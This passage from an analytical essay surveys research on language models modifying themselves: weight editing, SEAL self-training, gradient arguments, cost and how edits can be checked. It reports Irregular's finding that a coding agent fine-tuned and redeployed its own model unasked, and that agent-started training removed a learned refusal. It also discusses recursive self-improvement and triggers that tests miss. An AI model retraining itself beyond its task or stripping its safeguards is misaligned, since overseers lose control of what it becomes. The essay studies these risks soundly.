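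Much of what a language model knows, such as which words fit together, seems closer to recognising digits than to playing Breakout. Even on the games, every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher when it wrote its strategy in Python. So the prediction has support where a short program solves the task or one obstacle blocks an existing ability, but little support as a forecast about training in general.

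Fan and colleagues go further and call self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement", the process in which each improved model makes the next improvement. They argue that an edit lasts, unlike a prompt, and adds no computation to later answers. Making an edit also needs only forward passes, so a deployed model could improve between tasks without a training pipeline. These are good reasons to want the ability, but none of them makes it necessary. Fine-tuning also lasts and adds no computation to later answers, and a company that can serve a model of this size can usually rent the hardware to fine-tune it.

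They also compare the model to a person, whose brain does the work and changes itself without a separate training run. But people do not learn by examining their synapses and deciding which to strengthen. If anything, the comparison supports the view that a system can improve for a lifetime without access to the details of how it does so.

Fan and colleagues also argue that a model might be able to improve itself repeatedly. Larger models did better at editing themselves, so an improved model might be a better editor and find a further improvement. This requires an edit to improve the model's editing, and they measured only maths performance. Finishing more answers may well help with long editing sessions too, but nobody has checked. The gains they found also have a limit. If an edit made every answer finish, and the extra answers were as accurate as those that already finish, overall accuracy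 would rise from 57.2% to 86%. Any further gain would have to come from a different kind of edit.

Goedecke attributes the excitement about Astra to the idea that a superhuman ability to improve language models could start recursive self-improvement. The objection that a human researcher could have taken the same steps seems right about Astra's skill, but it is weaker evidence against recursive self-improvement. Human researchers do improve language models, and an AI editor with only human-level ability could matter if it were cheap enough to run in large numbers.

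### What a gradient provides without understanding

Ordinary training already does part of the second step. For a small change Δ to the weights, the loss L, which measures how badly the model does, changes by approximately

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ g · Δ

The gradient g has one entry for each weight, which gives the effect on the loss of slightly increasing that weight. Calculating all the entries takes only about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Training can therefore improve a model by changing 27 billion weights at once, even though neither the training program nor the model contains a description of what those weights do.

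An editor without a gradient has to find a good direction some other way, and guessing won't do. For a random direction among d weights, the average overlap with the gradient, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2 / (πd))

In a model with 27 billion weights, a small random edit changes the loss by about five millionths as much as a gradient step of the same length, and is as likely to make the model worse as better. Comparing activations from good and bad answers reduces the problem to choosing a strength along one direction, which an editor can do with a few dozen tests. Interpretation is valuable in these experiments largely because the rules forbid using gradients.

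### Training on self-written data

SEAL, which Zweiger and colleagues described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), lets a model direct its own training without seeing its weights. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads something new, such as a passage of text, and writes a "self-edit". This may be a list of implications of the passage, or instructions such as which learning rate to use.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning applies the self-edit to the model.
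3. The updated model takes a test on the new material.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits of the kind that improved its test results.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about a passage it could no longer see. It scored 32.7% before training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding implications that the model wrote itself raised the score to 39.7%, or to 47.0% when the model had first practiced writing them through two rounds of reinforcement learning. Implications written by the much stronger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for abstract visual puzzles. It succeeded 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right settings, so the result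 measures how well the model chooses settings, not how well it solves such puzzles in general.

SEAL has trouble with the last step in the table. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. The approximation above explains how this can happen. After a training step of size η on new text, the loss on old text changes by about

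−η · (g_old · g_new)

If the gradients for the old tasks and the new text point in partly opposite directions, the loss on the old tasks rises and the model forgets. Training on new text doesn't measure g_old, the gradient for the old tasks. Developers can mix in old examples, but only for abilities they thought to include. Edits made by reasoning have the same problem, because changing a shared layer also affects old tasks.

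### An agent that retrained its own model

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent fine-tuned the model it ran on. Irregular, an AI security company, set up a system in which one open model ran both the agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language and got none of the test queries right. The researchers asked the agent to make the application handle these queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent concluded that the model was causing the errors, fine-tuned it, and put the new version into service. Later copies of the agent would run on that version too.

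Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. An engineer would find the diagnosis fairly obvious, because no model knows an invented language. The agent could reach it without knowing anything about particular weights or activations, because it only needed to understand that its model lacked some knowledge and that language models in general can gain knowledge through training.

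In related experiments, training started by an agent stored sensitive information in the model and removed a refusal the model had learned. The model could later reproduce the information without the source. Irregular warns that the full effects of such training are difficult to determine. A model can thus change itself deliberately, in the sense of having a goal and choosing a method, without intending or knowing about most of the resulting change.

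Fine-tuning on examples is a standard method, and inventing a better one is probably much harder than using it. A model that improves itself by training may run out of known methods, and then it needs research ability whether or not it can read its weights.

### Inspecting a network while it trains

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes a mixture of the two approaches. An agent reads a network's internal state during training, looks for things the network is failing to learn, and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. It can also write short programs and insert them into the network as new layers. Gradient descent trains everything else, including how much the network relies on each program.

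The agent built some of its own measuring tools. It uses one, which doubleAI calls the phantom gradient, to measure demands that the network does not yet meet and decide where a new layer would help. In a test on classical algorithms, a normally trained network solved problems of the sizes it had seen in training but failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Layers that the agent added during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%. A program applies the same rule at every size, so we would expect it to do better on this kind of task than patterns learned from examples.

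doubleAI then had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash act as the agent on itself. With a layer that reads its activations, its accuracy on two 2026 maths competitions rose from 64% to 71%. The competitions have only about 60 problems between them, so the gain comes to about four problems, and it is weaker evidence than the result on algorithms. In both cases, interpretation helped choose where to intervene and gradient descent was still available for the many details that are hard to write as rules. This division of labour looks more practical than doing without either.

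### Whether editing pays

Goworek and colleagues doubt that weight editing is economical. Running a frontier model as an agent may cost more than training the small network it edits, and they think this would also undermine the hope of using edits for recursive self-improvement. The objection is strong for game networks, which are cheap to train. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, according to Barry, Astra found the loop direction in 15 minutes and then spent eight hours choosing weights. Barry's linear program replaces that second step, so much of the expense was avoidable.

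The objection is weaker for Fan and colleagues, whose editor was no larger than its target. The sessions behind their largest gains each took a few hours on one GPU. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a training step takes about six. A session that generates 10 million tokens of test answers therefore uses about as much compute as training on 3.3 million tokens, or some 800 answers of 4,096 tokens each. That is a modest but useful amount of fine-tuning data, and it could be selected from the answers the session has already generated. Without an experiment that gives editing and training the same amount of compute, this comparison doesn't strongly favour either method.

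### Whether anyone can check the result

Fan and colleagues also argue that edits are easier to check than training, because each one is code that a person can read, compare with others and undo. Undoing is a small advantage, since anyone can save the old weights before fine-tuning. Readability matters more, because an edit of the form uvᵀ can change a layer's output only along u, while full fine-tuning may change every layer in every direction.

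A short edit can have wide effects. Anyone can understand an instruction to add 0.5 to a bias in 48 layers, but they can predict almost nothing from it about how the edited model will write a poem or respond to a harmful request. Finding out requires testing, which can easily miss rare changes. If a new behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears only after a particular phrase, random prompts will almost never reveal it.

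Self-interpretation could in principle fill this gap by letting a changed model describe what the change did to it. Adapters trained by Goel and colleagues and by Shenoy and colleagues do this for hidden topics and habits. But they miss triggers and report behaviours that the model does not have, so they are far from reliable enough to use in deciding whether to approve an edit. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm each new version before use, after tests of its safety and task performance. This seems sensible because all of these methods reveal so little about side effects.

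### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

A model can change itself without interpreting itself. SEAL and Irregular's agent both changed the model they ran on without examining its weights or activations. A model might still need to understand itself to keep improving over many rounds without losing abilities or gaining unwanted ones. Forgetting has occurred in long sequences of self-training, but better tests and stored examples might control it without any interpretation.

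Self-interpretation is not sufficient for successful self-modification either. Qwen3.5-27B found the damaged matrix in its copy but lost much of the benefit by also changing healthy ones. A more careful experiment would have shown that those extra changes did harm. In other cases, no small edit can fix the problem even when the diagnosis is correct, as probably happened when Astra tried to improve the maths of the smallest Gemma 3 model. Similarly, a model that fails to recognise a kind of image would still need thousands of examples to learn it, even after the cause of the failure was understood.

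The evidence that interpretation helps is much better. On practice problems that the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B solved about 9% of the time, removing the loop direction from two layers raised accuracy to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to 12.5%. The editor, Astra, built the loop direction from four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that this worked substantially better than using Qwen's real answers.

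Even so, a sophisticated reader may not be necessary. Barry labelled Qwen's own text with a simple repetition detector, took the difference in average activations, and used the linear program for the remaining steps, in the layers Astra had chosen. The resulting edit scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same evaluation. Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by training the part that sets its strength, which reintroduces a gradient into a method advertised as gradient-free.

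All of this is evidence for interpreting a network, but very little of it depends on the network being the model's own. The editors compared activations numerically in code, which another model with the same files could also have done. No editor in these experiments relied on a feeling that something was wrong inside it, or on an explainer model's description of its thoughts. The closest test of verbal descriptions is still the 2024 experiment by Chen, Vondrick and Mao. Llama's descriptions of its activations helped select which activation to copy, but gradient descent then computed the new weights.
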